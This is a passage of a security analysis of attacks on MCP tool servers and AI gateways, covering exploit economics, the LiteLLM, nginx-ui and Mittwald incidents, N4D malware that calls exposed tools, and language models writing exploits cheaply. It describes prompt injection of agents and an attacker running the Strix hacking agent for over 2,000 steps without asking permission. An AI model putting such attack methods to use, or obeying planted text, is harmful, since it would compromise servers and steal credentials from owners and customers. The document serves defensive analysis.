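| Browser plug-ins | 454 days |

This order fits the idea that attackers replace exploits faster where owners patch faster, since people rarely updated plug-ins at the time. However, Allodi and Massacci had no data on update rates for each kind of software and relied on general knowledge. The gap between servers and Internet Explorer was also only weakly significant (p = 0.08). The prediction of one exploit per version is least well supported for tool servers, which resemble server software more than plug-ins.

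The regression explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit, so other factors mattered a lot. Allodi and colleagues also consider whether turnover was slow because only a few people could write good exploits, or because attackers had trouble finding suppliers they could trust. They think the first explanation is unlikely because many sellers competed in the underground markets. Allodi (2018) joined one such market in Russia to study what makes criminals adopt new attacks.

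The biggest limitation is probably the age of the records, which run from July 2009 to July 2012, when mass attackers mostly wanted control of Windows PCs. Exploits have become easier to write since then, and under the model, easier exploits mean shorter waits. The finding that attackers avoid unnecessary work is more likely to still hold than the finding that they wait 800 days.

### How IoT malware chooses its targets

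More recent evidence comes from the Internet of Things (IoT), the home routers, cameras and other small devices that people connect to the internet and rarely update. These devices resemble tool servers in that many makers build them, many owners leave them open to the internet, and security was often an afterthought.

In *From Disclosure to Exploitation*, Al Alsadi (2025) ran 11,893 malware programs, captured by honeypots in Japan between 2018 and 2021, in a closed test environment. Of these, 2,256 made no attempt to spread. Of the 9,637 that did, 7,008 (73%) only tried to log in with common passwords, and the other 2,629 used exploits for particular flaws. Most of this malware therefore relied on a method that works on any device with a common password and requires no knowledge of the product.

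Al Alsadi then looked at why some exploits turned up much more often than others. The most common, for a flaw in a Huawei router, appeared 2,177 times, while 12 exploits appeared only once. About 1.5 million of the Huawei routers were visible on the internet, compared with a median of 485 devices for all the flaws in the study. A statistical model of 49 cases gave these results:

- A tenfold larger number of visible devices went with about 25% more appearances.
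- Exploits for routers appeared nearly four times as often as those for most other devices.
- Each extra step that an owner had to follow to install a patch went with 30% more appearances.
- Each extra line in the published demonstration code went with about 1% fewer.
- The CVSS severity score made no measurable difference.

These results fit a work-averse attacker, who wants many devices, little effort and owners who don't patch. But the effect of popularity is surprisingly weak. Ten times as many devices brought only 25% more use, far less than expected if attackers chose targets by the number of devices alone.

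Some of the other results are less certain. Command-injection flaws appeared 16 times as often as flaws of "other" types, but that comparison group had only three cases. Flaws with a patch appeared less often than those without one, but the difference could be due to chance. The finding on severity is also doubtful because 17 of the 49 cases have a score of zero, which probably means they were never scored. The study included only flaws that somebody had exploited, so its results show which exploits became popular but can't explain why attackers never touched most of the other known flaws.

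In a separate sample of 17,720 malware programs, Al Alsadi found that exploits first appeared an average of 29 months after the flaw became public and stayed in use for an average of 38 months. The delay varied greatly between flaws. Attackers could wait because the devices would still be there, unpatched, two years later.

### How well the assumptions fit tool servers

The models share a few assumptions that probably hold for tool servers. Attackers prefer cheap methods that already work, they need enough victims to cover their costs, and severity scores poorly predict which vulnerabilities they will exploit. Other assumptions fit tool servers badly, and the resulting errors don't all bias the predictions in the same direction.

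**The number of victims.** O'Donnell could treat Windows and the Mac as single targets because one piece of malware worked on most machines of each kind. Tool servers share a protocol but run different code, so a flaw in one server affects only copies of that server. The median server in MCP's official registry has a single star on GitHub. MCP's overall popularity is therefore a poor guide to *N*. A purpose-built exploit is most likely to be profitable when the flaw is in widely installed software, such as a developer kit, a framework or a gateway.

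Whether an exploit repays its cost depends heavily on its success rate. To break even, a $20,000 exploit that worked on all 915 exposed Langflow copies counted by OX Security would need to earn only about $22 from each. If it worked on 2% of them, it would need to earn about $1,100 from each victim. Missing authentication raises an attack's success rate and also lowers its cost. Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 MCP servers that required no credential. If a script that lists and calls their tools cost $500 to write, earning $200 from each of three victims would cover it.

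**The value of each victim.** O'Donnell assumed that every computer was worth the same, and warned in 2011 that this might not hold for phones, as Computerwoche reports. It is far from true for tool servers, which vary widely in value. Many are test servers with nothing on them, while an AI gateway, which routes requests to several model providers, may hold the keys to all those providers and to a company's databases, so one break-in can give access to many systems.

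If a victim on the new platform is worth *k* times as much as one on the old, the threshold in O'Donnell's formula becomes (1 − *d*) / (*k* + 1 − *d*). With *d* at 80%, the threshold falls from 16.7% when victims on both platforms are worth the same to about 2% when those on the new platform are worth ten times as much. High-value victims can therefore attract attackers to an interface that is still rare, provided there are enough of them to cover the cost of the exploit.

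Uneven value also makes the attacker's income less predictable. Suppose 1% of victims hold keys worth $20,000 and the rest hold nothing. The average is $200 per victim, the same as in the profitable example at the start, but an attacker with 200 victims would have about a 13% chance of finding no keys (0.99²⁰⁰). Allodi and colleagues assume that attackers don't mind such risks. However, a small criminal group that needs an income every month may prefer a method that pays less but more reliably.

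Herley's account of stolen bank passwords is less reassuring for keys to cloud services or AI models, because a thief can use such a key directly, for example to run programs at the owner's expense, without an accomplice to move money. The owner can still cancel the key, and a spending limit caps the loss. The value of a stolen key therefore depends on what it allows and how quickly its owner notices the theft, and both vary too widely for an average value to be useful. A stolen customer database is harder to sell, though a criminal can threaten to publish it unless the owner pays.

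In Herley's account, targeted attackers struggle to find victims worth attacking because value is hard to see from outside. An open tool server removes part of this difficulty by giving any caller a list of its tools. Automated requests for these lists take almost no effort per server, so the search is scalable even if the theft that follows is not.

The list is still an imperfect guide. A tool that queries a database looks the same whether the database holds 5,000 real customers or ten invented ones. Honeypots also deliberately offer attractive tools. The attacker may have to call the tool to find out, which takes more effort and leaves evidence in the server's logs.

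**How long an exploit lasts.** IoT attackers can wait for years because routers stay in place, but Padilla found that many tool servers stop responding within days. Developers also release new versions of MCP software often, and some local set-ups fetch the newest one at every launch. If an exploit takes months to write, few of its original targets may be left. Stolen keys keep working after the server has gone, until somebody cancels them, so a short campaign to collect keys can be worthwhile even when long-term control of the servers would not be.

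A work-averse attacker would first try methods that already work elsewhere. Tool servers have many of the same flaws as websites, so criminals can reuse their existing techniques and scanning tools. Calling a tool on an open server is the nearest equivalent to guessing a router's password. If the IoT pattern holds, most early attacks on MCP software will be generic, and exploits that depend on the protocol will remain a minority as long as the generic ones succeed. The first confirmed attacks would then show that MCP software was easy to reach, not that attackers had started developing exploits specific to the protocol.

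Planted text fits the models least well. An attacker who writes a misleading bug report has no exploit code to develop and can send the same text to thousands of organisations. Development effort, a major factor in the work-averse model, therefore hardly matters here. The main limits are the success rate and the value of what the agent can reach, and the attacker can't observe either without trying.

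## Does AI make less common software worth attacking?

Writing an exploit takes about the same effort whether a program has a thousand users or a million, so mass attackers have concentrated on popular software. In May 2025, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models would change this. Little-used programs often contain flaws that are easy to find because nobody has looked for them, but an attacker still had to pay a skilled person to study the program and write the exploit. If a model can do that work for a few dollars, programs with only thousands of users become worth attacking too.

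Their second claim concerns what happens after a break-in. Criminals have had to choose between attacking millions of victims in the same way and studying one valuable victim closely. Ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, works on almost anyone, but many people would pay more to keep something on their computers private. A model could read each victim's files and find it. In the break-even condition *N* × *s* × *v* > *C*, cheaper exploits lower *C* and tailored attacks raise *v*. Models make mistakes, but these cost an attacker little. If one attack in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the revenue.

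Others have since made similar arguments. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) credits Adam Chlipala with the sharpest version, which is that most software was never technically secure and escaped attack only because experts had better uses for their time. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* names likely targets, such as the routers and printers in regional banks and hospitals, which someone may have to patch in person.

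### What the 2025 experiments cost

Carlini and colleagues tested tailored attacks on a public collection of half a million emails to and from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. They searched the emails for passwords with a conventional scanner for sensitive data and with inexpensive language models.

| | Conventional scanner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
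| Share of findings that were correct | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
| Cost | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

They estimate that the model is worth its price if a password sells for more than 40 cents. A more expensive model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also inferred from one employee's messages that he was having an affair with a colleague. A search for fixed patterns would probably have missed this. But running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per employee.

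To test the claim about uncommon software, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54, of which 19 had real flaws, three of them serious. The model's fees came to $270, or $90 per serious flaw. If an attack worked on 2% of 1,000 users, the attacker would need to make only $4.50 from each of the 20 victims to cover that. However, the model could not yet write working exploits, so the researchers had to check its reports by hand, and that labour would have cost an attacker far more than the fees. The researchers judged the attack unprofitable at the time, noting that companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of similar flaws.

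### How the break-even point moves

In the invented example from the last section, an exploit cost $20,000 to develop and worked on 2% of reachable servers. The table varies only the development cost.

| Development cost | Victims needed at $200 each | Servers within reach needed at $200 each | Victims needed at $30 each | Servers within reach needed at $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 667 | 33,333 |
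| $2,000 | 10 | 500 | 67 | 3,333 |
| $200 | 1 | 50 | 7 | 333 |

At $200 per victim, attacking the 915 exposed copies of Langflow would bring in about $3,700, enough to cover a $2,000 exploit. If the exploit cost $200, even attacking a product with 50 reachable copies would break even.

Attacking one such small target is risky, because an attacker with 50 servers in reach has a 36% chance of getting no victims (0.98⁵⁰). Attacking a hundred small products would make the overall result more predictable. Developing exploits for all of them would cost $2 million at the old price and $20,000 at the new one, so cheap exploits let an attacker treat many small products as one large target.

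Attackers may not target less common software even if AI makes exploits cheaper to develop. The same models also write exploits for popular software, where the savings may bring more profit, and an attacker who avoids extra work has no reason to switch while an old method still pays well.

### What models could do in 2026, and at what price

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) is the closest test of the argument. It describes a system that reads a JavaScript package, looks for flaws, writes an exploit and runs it to see whether it works. The researchers tried it on 260 recent packages from the npm library that a simple pattern search had marked as suspicious. The system produced exploits for 84 packages, and the researchers accepted 36 after checking them by hand. The best conventional tool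 produced two. Across all the packages in the study, the model's fees averaged about 9 cents per package. At that rate, the 36 valid exploits cost about 64 cents each, not counting the time spent checking.

The flaws included command injection and path errors, which are also common in tool servers. Checking all 21,643 servers in MCP's official registry at 9 cents each would cost about $1,900. If Kraishan's corrected rate for command injection (0.18%) holds across the registry, about 40 servers have that flaw. But many of the registry's servers probably have almost no users, and attacking a server that nobody runs isn't worthwhile however little the exploit costs.

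Finding new flaws in well-tested software is still much more expensive. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost just under $20,000 and found dozens of flaws, the worst of which let an outsider crash a machine. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

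Known flaws are cheaper to exploit, since an attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see what the supplier fixed, then attack machines that have not been updated. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview the patches for 21 Windows flaws. It wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. From 18 Firefox patches it produced eight exploits in about 12 hours, though only against the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws studied.

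Anthropic at first gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, but by November 2026 models that anyone can download could also write difficult exploits. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work into stages and has several agents try different approaches at once. With the downloadable model GLM-5.2, the system turned 79 of 225 known flaws into working exploits, at an average cost of $4.80 per attempt, compared with about $147 for GPT-5.6 on the same benchmark. The paper reports 18.9 successes per $1,000, or about $53 each, although 79 successes in 225 attempts at $4.80 works out to about $14 each. Either way, a working exploit costs far less than $2,000, and no provider can cut off a criminal who runs the model privately.

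Agents do much worse without a program's source code. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), which gave them only the compiled program, they could trigger the flaw in most tasks, but OpenAI's Codex turned only 20% into exploits, Claude 6% and Kimi none. This limitation does little to protect open-source MCP servers, whose code anyone can read.

Smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, allow a more direct test of profit because a successful exploit pays out at once. Anthropic reports a simulation in which AI agents examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. The fees for GPT-5 came to $3,476, leaving $218, or about 8 cents per contract. Cheaper models would probably widen the margin. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploiting smart contracts at 37 cents per case, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored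 42.3% at $4.45. But few tool servers hold money that an exploit can take directly, so their attackers have more work to do after breaking in.

### How quickly attackers reached LiteLLM

If AI models have made exploits easy to develop, attacks should begin sooner after a flaw is disclosed. People often cite two flaws in the AI gateway LiteLLM as evidence of this, though neither is in its MCP functions.

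The first flaw was an SQL injection, which lets a caller's text run as part of a database query. LiteLLM inserted the caller's key into a query before checking whether the key was valid, so anyone who could reach the gateway could read its database. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt about 36 hours after disclosure. The second flaw was in a feature that lets administrators test their own code, and it allowed that code to escape its sandbox. Zenity, another security company, gives two timings for this flaw, which the dates reconcile. *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* (Zenity Labs) reports that the first probes arrived on the day of the fix, and *Proof Over Prediction* (Zenity) reports exploitation within five days of disclosure.

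| | SQL injection | Sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| First public notice | April 20, on LiteLLM's own repository | April 10 |
| Next step | April 24, in GitHub's global database | April 15, fix released |
| First recorded attempt | April 26 | April 15 |
| Delay from the next step | 36 hours | Same day |
| Delay from the first public notice | 5 days and 7 hours | 5 days |

Sysdig counts from the global database because many defenders get their alerts there. But an attacker watching LiteLLM's repository could have started four days earlier, so the first public notice is a better starting point for judging how fast attackers worked.

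The first recorded request with code that could escape the sandbox came in May, at least three weeks after disclosure rather than five days. Zenity Labs recorded 569 requests through May 24. Of these, 520 came on April 15, and all 520 were the same harmless check, a request that tried a guessed administrator key and asked the gateway to run a trivial piece of code. The feature was meant to run code for anyone with a valid key. When Zenity Labs replayed the May code in a laboratory, it escaped the sandbox, but only because the test gateway accepted the key.

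We can't tell from these delays whether a model wrote the attacks. SQL injection is old and well understood, and a competent person could read the advisory and write an attack in an afternoon. Attackers also had an obvious reason to hurry, because the gateway stores keys. The attacker in the Sysdig case went straight to the three database tables that hold keys, and corrected the capitalisation of a table name after a first attempt failed. Clark thinks the attacker had either read LiteLLM's public code or used a language model. A practitioner quoted in SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* said exploitation had become more precise and more accessible, but not faster.

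Zenity's decoys captured direct evidence of AI use. One attacker used a decoy to run Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, against a French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Another, working with Codex, accidentally exposed a scanner for finding LiteLLM gateways. So some attackers use AI to build tools for a particular product. But LiteLLM is popular, with close to 100 million downloads a month according to Zenity, and the older economic models also predict quick attacks on popular software that holds valuable keys. A rise in attacks on products with a few hundred or a few thousand users would better support Carlini and colleagues' argument, but neither Sysdig nor Zenity reports one.

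### Why cheap discovery may not make attacks cheap

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that finding flaws is not becoming a commodity. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells tools for finding them. The main evidence is the price brokers pay for the best exploits, which rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now between $7 million and $9 million. If AI had made such exploits plentiful, their price should have fallen. Vlcek reasons that a flaw is valuable only while few people know about it. People who ask the same public model a simple question all get much the same answer, so the flaws it finds easily are worth almost nothing.

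The prices are real evidence about the hardest targets but weak evidence about obscure software. The top price buys an exploit that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by the owner. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that such prices are for exclusive, working capability and that they rise when platforms become harder to attack. Vlcek also accepts that shallow discovery has become cheap, especially in code that nobody has examined closely, which is the kind of software Carlini and colleagues had in mind. Exclusivity also matters less for such software, because an exploit keeps working after it becomes public if owners never install a patch, although attackers then have to compete for the same victims.

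Vlcek is more persuasive in arguing that a target's value depends on where it sits and how many organisations use it. Some of the most damaging recent flaws, such as the one in the file-transfer program MOVEit, were technically ordinary, but they were in software that thousands of organisations used and outsiders could reach. On this view, a gateway or a popular framework remains a better target than a rare tool server, even if exploits for both take no effort to obtain.

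Attackers also have costs beyond developing the exploit. Xiao and colleagues note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all still take time and resources. Criminals must also sell what they steal and avoid arrest. If these other costs add $3,000 to a campaign and each victim brings in $200, cutting the development cost from $20,000 to $20 reduces the number of victims needed to break even from 115 to 16. Without the other costs, it would fall from 100 to one. An attacker who targets a hundred small products may have to pay some of these costs a hundred times, and leaves evidence in many more places.

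AI can also reduce some of these costs, which may matter more for tool servers than cheap exploits. An attacker needs no exploit for the 3,233 open servers that Zhou and colleagues found, only a way to pick out the few that hold something valuable. Using a model to search one Enron employee's email for passwords cost about 40 to 67 cents. If assessing a server cost the same, assessing all 3,233 would cost between $1,300 and $2,200.

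### Whether defenders gain as much

Developers can use the same models to check their own code before release, and Chlipala also expects them to do so. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other important software, and gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so they could start fixing them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but accept that attackers could have the advantage at first.

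Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, partly because people were checking the most serious reports before sending them on. Maintainers of less common software often don't respond at all. Ni and colleagues reported all 36 of their confirmed flaws and had heard back from three maintainers. In the 2025 experiment, only one of the developers with flawed Chrome extensions replied and issued a fix.

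AI therefore probably helps defenders most with popular software, which has people to fix it and often updates itself, and helps attackers most with software that has a few hundred or a few thousand users and no active maintainer. An organisation that depends on such a tool server can scan the code as cheaply as an attacker can, but may have to write the fix itself.

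## When did attacks on exposed tool servers begin?

Scanners were finding exposed MCP servers by November 2025, and by the summer of 2026 attackers were running commands through them. The date when exploitation began depends on the standard of evidence. Reports of command injection against MCP servers date from January 2026, and one report describes attackers exploiting a specific MCP flaw in March. Detailed records of what attackers did after gaining access begin only in May.

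All these attacks went straight to a server over the network. Malicious packages, which users install themselves, have a separate history.

### November 2025: discovery without attacks

GreyNoise, which records internet-wide scanning, set up three kinds of decoy MCP server in 2025. One accepted requests from anyone, to capture background scanning. Another required a key, to catch people guessing credentials. The last imitated a developer's server with an exposed key, to see whether anyone would take it.

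Scanners found every decoy within days, and activity then levelled off. They sent the same web and login probes that any machine on the internet receives, and none sent an attack specific to MCP. However, GreyNoise's wider network of sensors recorded a growing number of scanners looking for MCP endpoints.

*What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a short commentary from the same week, calls it strange that not even security companies seemed to be scanning the decoys for MCP. It also notes that the experiment did not include a server whose code was public on GitHub. A few quiet decoys can't rule out attacks elsewhere. Still, a company that sells threat data gains little by reporting that its decoys were quiet, although the same post also promoted GreyNoise's own MCP server.

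### January 2026: scanners look for MCP

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a honeypot that Pillar Security ran for 40 days in December and January. The honeypot imitated common mistakes in setting up AI services and recorded 35,000 attack sessions. By late January, 60% of the traffic was reconnaissance aimed at MCP endpoints.

The better-known part of their report concerns a criminal business that resold stolen access to AI models at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Its operator tested exposed model servers two to eight hours after public scans had found them. But Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between this business and the MCP reconnaissance, which they attribute to someone else, so the market for stolen model access does not establish what the MCP scanners wanted.

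Cohen and Fogel think the scanners were preparing to move from MCP servers into the networks behind them. That is possible, but reconnaissance looks much the same whatever its purpose. The finding is good evidence of scanning aimed at MCP, but it doesn't reliably show how many people were doing it, because the 60% is a share of traffic and one busy scanner can produce most of the traffic on a honeypot.

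The first sign of exploitation came the same month. OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026) says that GreyNoise saw three attack campaigns from January 3 to 9. One used command injection against MCP servers, and another used React2Shell, a web flaw unrelated to MCP. GreyNoise detected the campaigns through callbacks, in which the attacker's command makes the target contact an address the attacker is watching, confirming that the command ran.

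A callback test is an attempt at exploitation, but a researcher looking for flaws may also send one. OffSeq's machine-written summary does not name the MCP software, count the attempts or mention a victim. But it shows that the quiet period GreyNoise described in November had ended within about two months.

### March 2026: nginx-ui

nginx is a program that many websites use to receive their visitors' requests, and nginx-ui is a web interface for managing it. Its developers had added MCP support so that an administrator could ask an AI assistant to change a site's settings. In March 2026 the security company Pluto Security found that part of this new interface had no login check. The flaw, CVE-2026-33032, scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS.

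Pluto Security (2026) traces the mistake to how nginx-ui protected the two web addresses it used for MCP. A client opened a session at the first address and listened there for replies, but sent its tool calls to the second. The developers protected the first address with a login check and a list of permitted IP addresses, but the second with only the list. The list was empty on every new installation, and nginx-ui treated an empty list as permission for everyone.

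The second address gave access to 12 tools, seven of which could change the server. One of those seven wrote a new configuration file and made nginx load it immediately. An attacker could use these tools to route a site's traffic through another machine, record administrators' credentials or take the site offline. Pluto used the search engine Shodan to find 2,689 copies of nginx-ui on the public internet, but did not count how many had the flaw.

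Pluto says the attack needs no credentials, but by its own description the attacker must first open a session at the protected address, using a secret that nginx-ui issues to MCP clients, and then make unauthenticated calls at the other address. SC Media's *Nginx-ui MCP missing authentication flaw actively exploited* (2026) attributes the danger to attackers who have a session ID. A second nginx-ui flaw, CVE-2026-27944, let strangers download a backup without logging in. A backup might well contain the secret, which would make the two flaws much more dangerous together.

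Pluto reported the flaw on March 4, and the maintainers released a fix on March 15. They added the missing one-line login check and a test that fails if either address accepts a request without a login. According to Rapid7 (2026), Pluto published some technical details the day the fix was released. The CVE followed on March 28.

The claim that attackers exploited the flaw in March comes from Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026), which lists the flaw among 31 vulnerabilities exploited that month. The entry is a single table row with no exact date, number of attacks or description of what the attackers did, so it doesn't show whether they started before or after the fix.

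On April 13, VulnCheck added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, which Pluto treats as public confirmation. But according to Rapid7, Recorded Future's report was published the same day, so VulnCheck may have added the flaw because of that report rather than because it saw attacks itself. Attackers probably did exploit the flaw, because the attack is easy and malware documented in June contains what looks like code for both nginx-ui flaws. The available evidence does not support a more precise date than "probably March".

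Sources also disagree about which version is safe.

| Source | Versions affected |
|---|---|
| Pluto Security | 2.3.3 and earlier |
| The official CVE record | 2.3.5 and earlier |
| GitHub's advisory | 1.99 and earlier |

Pluto checked the source code and found the missing login check in version 2.3.4, which is better evidence than a version number in a database. The CVE record, as Rapid7 reproduces it, also says no patch was available, although the maintainers had released one about two weeks earlier. Administrators did not have to work out which version fixed the flaw, because Rapid7 advised them to install 2.3.6, which all the sources treat as safe. The confusion matters more for automated scanners, which would have reported a repaired server as vulnerable or a vulnerable one as safe, depending on which record they used.

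### From June 2026: LiteLLM

Attackers targeted other parts of the AI gateway LiteLLM before they attacked its MCP functions. In April, they tried to exploit two flaws in those parts within days of disclosure.

The first MCP flaw, CVE-2026-42271, was in a feature that lets users test an MCP server before saving its settings. When the settings described a stdio server, LiteLLM ran whatever command they contained, the same hazard OX Security had described in the official SDKs. LiteLLM required a valid key but did not check whether it belonged to an administrator, according to *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. Anyone with an ordinary user's key could therefore run commands on the gateway's machine. Version 1.83.7 restricted the feature to administrators.

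Attackers may not have needed a key. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the security company Horizon3.ai found that a flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses, could let someone without a key get past the key check (CVE-2026-48710).

On June 8, a month after the CVE's publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the LiteLLM flaw to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. CISA's listing is stronger evidence than a row in a vendor's table, but there were again no public details of the attacks, and no one had confirmed that attackers were also using the Starlette flaw.

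The cloud security company Wiz ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM and other AI software, and described the attacks on them in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Attackers submitted settings for a fake stdio server whose command ran a script that downloaded a cryptominer, a program that earns cryptocurrency with somebody else's computer. The script then replied as a genuine MCP server would, so LiteLLM reported a successful test. It also deleted its files from the disk while the miner kept running in memory. Attackers returned the output of their commands in the description of a fake tool.

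The attackers who exploited this flaw knew how MCP works. They only needed to supply a command, but they used the protocol to hide the attack and carry its results.

Wiz's evidence on the second flaw, CVE-2026-59822, is weaker. When LiteLLM's MCP gateway failed to validate a login token, it returned a user record with no restrictions instead of refusing the request. Any token, even a single letter, therefore gave full access to the gateway's MCP functions. Wiz reports that attackers exploited this flaw on its honeypots, but the request it published was for a list of AI models, not a call to an MCP tool. A scanner looking for free model access might send the same request, with a meaningless token, to any AI gateway. The request shows that somebody tested whether the gateway would let them in, but not that they wanted the tools or knew about this flaw.

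A honeypot also has no real data to steal. The best account of a real LiteLLM victim is in Microsoft's August 26 report on break-ins to three kinds of AI software. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers took these steps.

1. They ran commands from inside the gateway's own process.
2. They searched its settings for keys to AI providers, the gateway's master key and database passwords, and sent what they found to their own server.
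3. They installed hidden programs and prepared the machine for mining, which included removing other criminals' miners.
4. They used a stolen password to open the gateway's database and copied the tables that hold model settings and user keys.
5. They added a login key of their own so they could return.

The break-in is certain, and MCP likely played a part in it. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers probably came in through the exposed gateway, in a way "consistent with" combining the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. The commands started in the gateway's process, which fits that explanation, but they could also have started there if the attackers had used another route, such as a stolen key or a different LiteLLM flaw.

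The evidence of a link to ransomware is even weaker. Wiz says outside researchers connected the Qilin ransomware group to the combined attack, but Wiz did not observe the group's involvement firsthand. CISA's June entry lists ransomware use as unknown, though the entry may predate the research.

### Summer 2026: scanning becomes routine

By July, even servers that did not run MCP could receive MCP messages. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small web host. The host served a WordPress site and a few other low-traffic sites and had no AI software, but 49 addresses sent it the opening message of an MCP session. Each message was correctly formed, so the senders were using software written for the protocol. Other requests probed for the settings and password files of AI coding assistants such as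 Claude and Cursor, and for AI models open to the public.

Santander Pelaez, who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center (a volunteer service that tracks attacks), concludes that this was not the work of one researcher. That is probably right, but it could have been the work of several researchers, since Censys and Padilla were both counting MCP servers that summer or shortly before. The searches for password files are harder to explain as research, although the diary does not show whether they came from the same 49 addresses.

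A honeypot with working tools can show which visitors use a server's tools rather than just counting exposed servers. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment in which researchers left an MCP server on the internet without authentication from May to July 2026.

| Stage | Sources |
|---|---|
| Reached the server | About 1,000 |
| Sent MCP messages | 596 |
| Exploited the server | 24 |

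Only 4% of the sources that used the protocol went on to attack. If the same share applied to the 49 addresses in the SANS diary, about two would have belonged to attackers. That is a rough guess from a single honeypot, but it shows that counting scanners can greatly overstate the threat.

The 24 attackers ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked in the server's store of secrets 248 times. Nineteen searched for credentials, and four tried to break out of the container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Attackers later used three stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the owner's expense. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with so few attackers, one or two persistent ones could account for most of that rise. The summary also doesn't name the researchers, which makes their methods hard to check.

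### Malware that calls MCP tools

Some of the growth in mid-2026 came from automation. In June the researcher German Fernandez documented N4D, malware that attacks MCP servers. Datadog's *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) describes how the malware opens an MCP session, requests the list of tools, and calls any whose names suggest that they run commands, read files or query databases. The attack exploits no bug that could be patched, because the server's operator set it up to offer these tools to strangers.

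Datadog confirmed this by running a recent version of the malware in a closed network with a fake MCP server. It found the command tool, called it with a harmless test command and reported the result to a fake controller. It made 1,534 tool calls in 30 seconds, but only because the test network answered every request, so that rate doesn't measure its speed on the internet.

N4D is close to the low-effort script described earlier. It relies only on the protocol, so it can attack any server that lacks authentication, whoever wrote the server. For this kind of attack, the number of potential victims does depend on the popularity of MCP as a whole.

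MCP is only one of the malware's methods. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026), which uses another name for the same malware, lists more than 20, including attacks on databases, container systems and weak passwords. MCP tool calls have the highest priority. In another test, Datadog blocked the malware's connections and saw it try to contact 742 addresses on 37 ports in two minutes. Most of those ports have nothing to do with agent tools.

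N4D's operators also try to avoid honeypots by blacklisting any address that has been attacked ten or more times without the expected result. A honeypot that appears to accept everything may therefore record several attacks and then none, even while the malware continues to spread.

The message in the SANS diary had a different client name and protocol version from N4D's, so at least two programs written for MCP were probably scanning the internet by July.

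### Did anyone attack the agents?

None of the attacks described so far needed a language model to make a mistake. The only honeypot evidence of manipulated agents comes from Wiz, which describes prompt injection against four kinds of AI software, including LangChain and Flowise. The software ran a command that contacted an address the attacker controlled. Wiz believes attackers had sent a prompt telling an agent to run the command. Some sessions ended with a cryptominer on the machine.

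Wiz observed the commands and the miner, but it did not capture the prompts. It inferred a likely example from the programs that ran and from injection methods already in public guides. Several of these products have also had ordinary flaws that let outsiders run commands, and an attack through one of those flaws could leave similar traces. Wiz also does not report that the text arrived through MCP. These cases may be examples of manipulation, but they are not evidence that attackers were manipulating agents through a tool protocol.

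### October 2026: the Mittwald breach

The clearest case of damage to outsiders was an attack in the autumn on Mittwald, a German web hosting company whose MCP server let customers manage their accounts through AI assistants. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the company's own statements.

The attacker first tested a weakness in the MCP server on October 21. Over the following days he registered trial accounts and behaved much like an ordinary customer, while trying some simple injection attacks. On October 27 he opened another account and exploited the weakness five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual activity on November 4, identified the MCP server as the way in and switched it off. Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects.

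The attacker stole session tokens, which a service accepts as proof that a user has already logged in. Each token gave the attacker a customer's full rights in the control panel, and neither a strong password nor a second login step would have helped. Only customers who had used the MCP server were affected, because the server held only their tokens.

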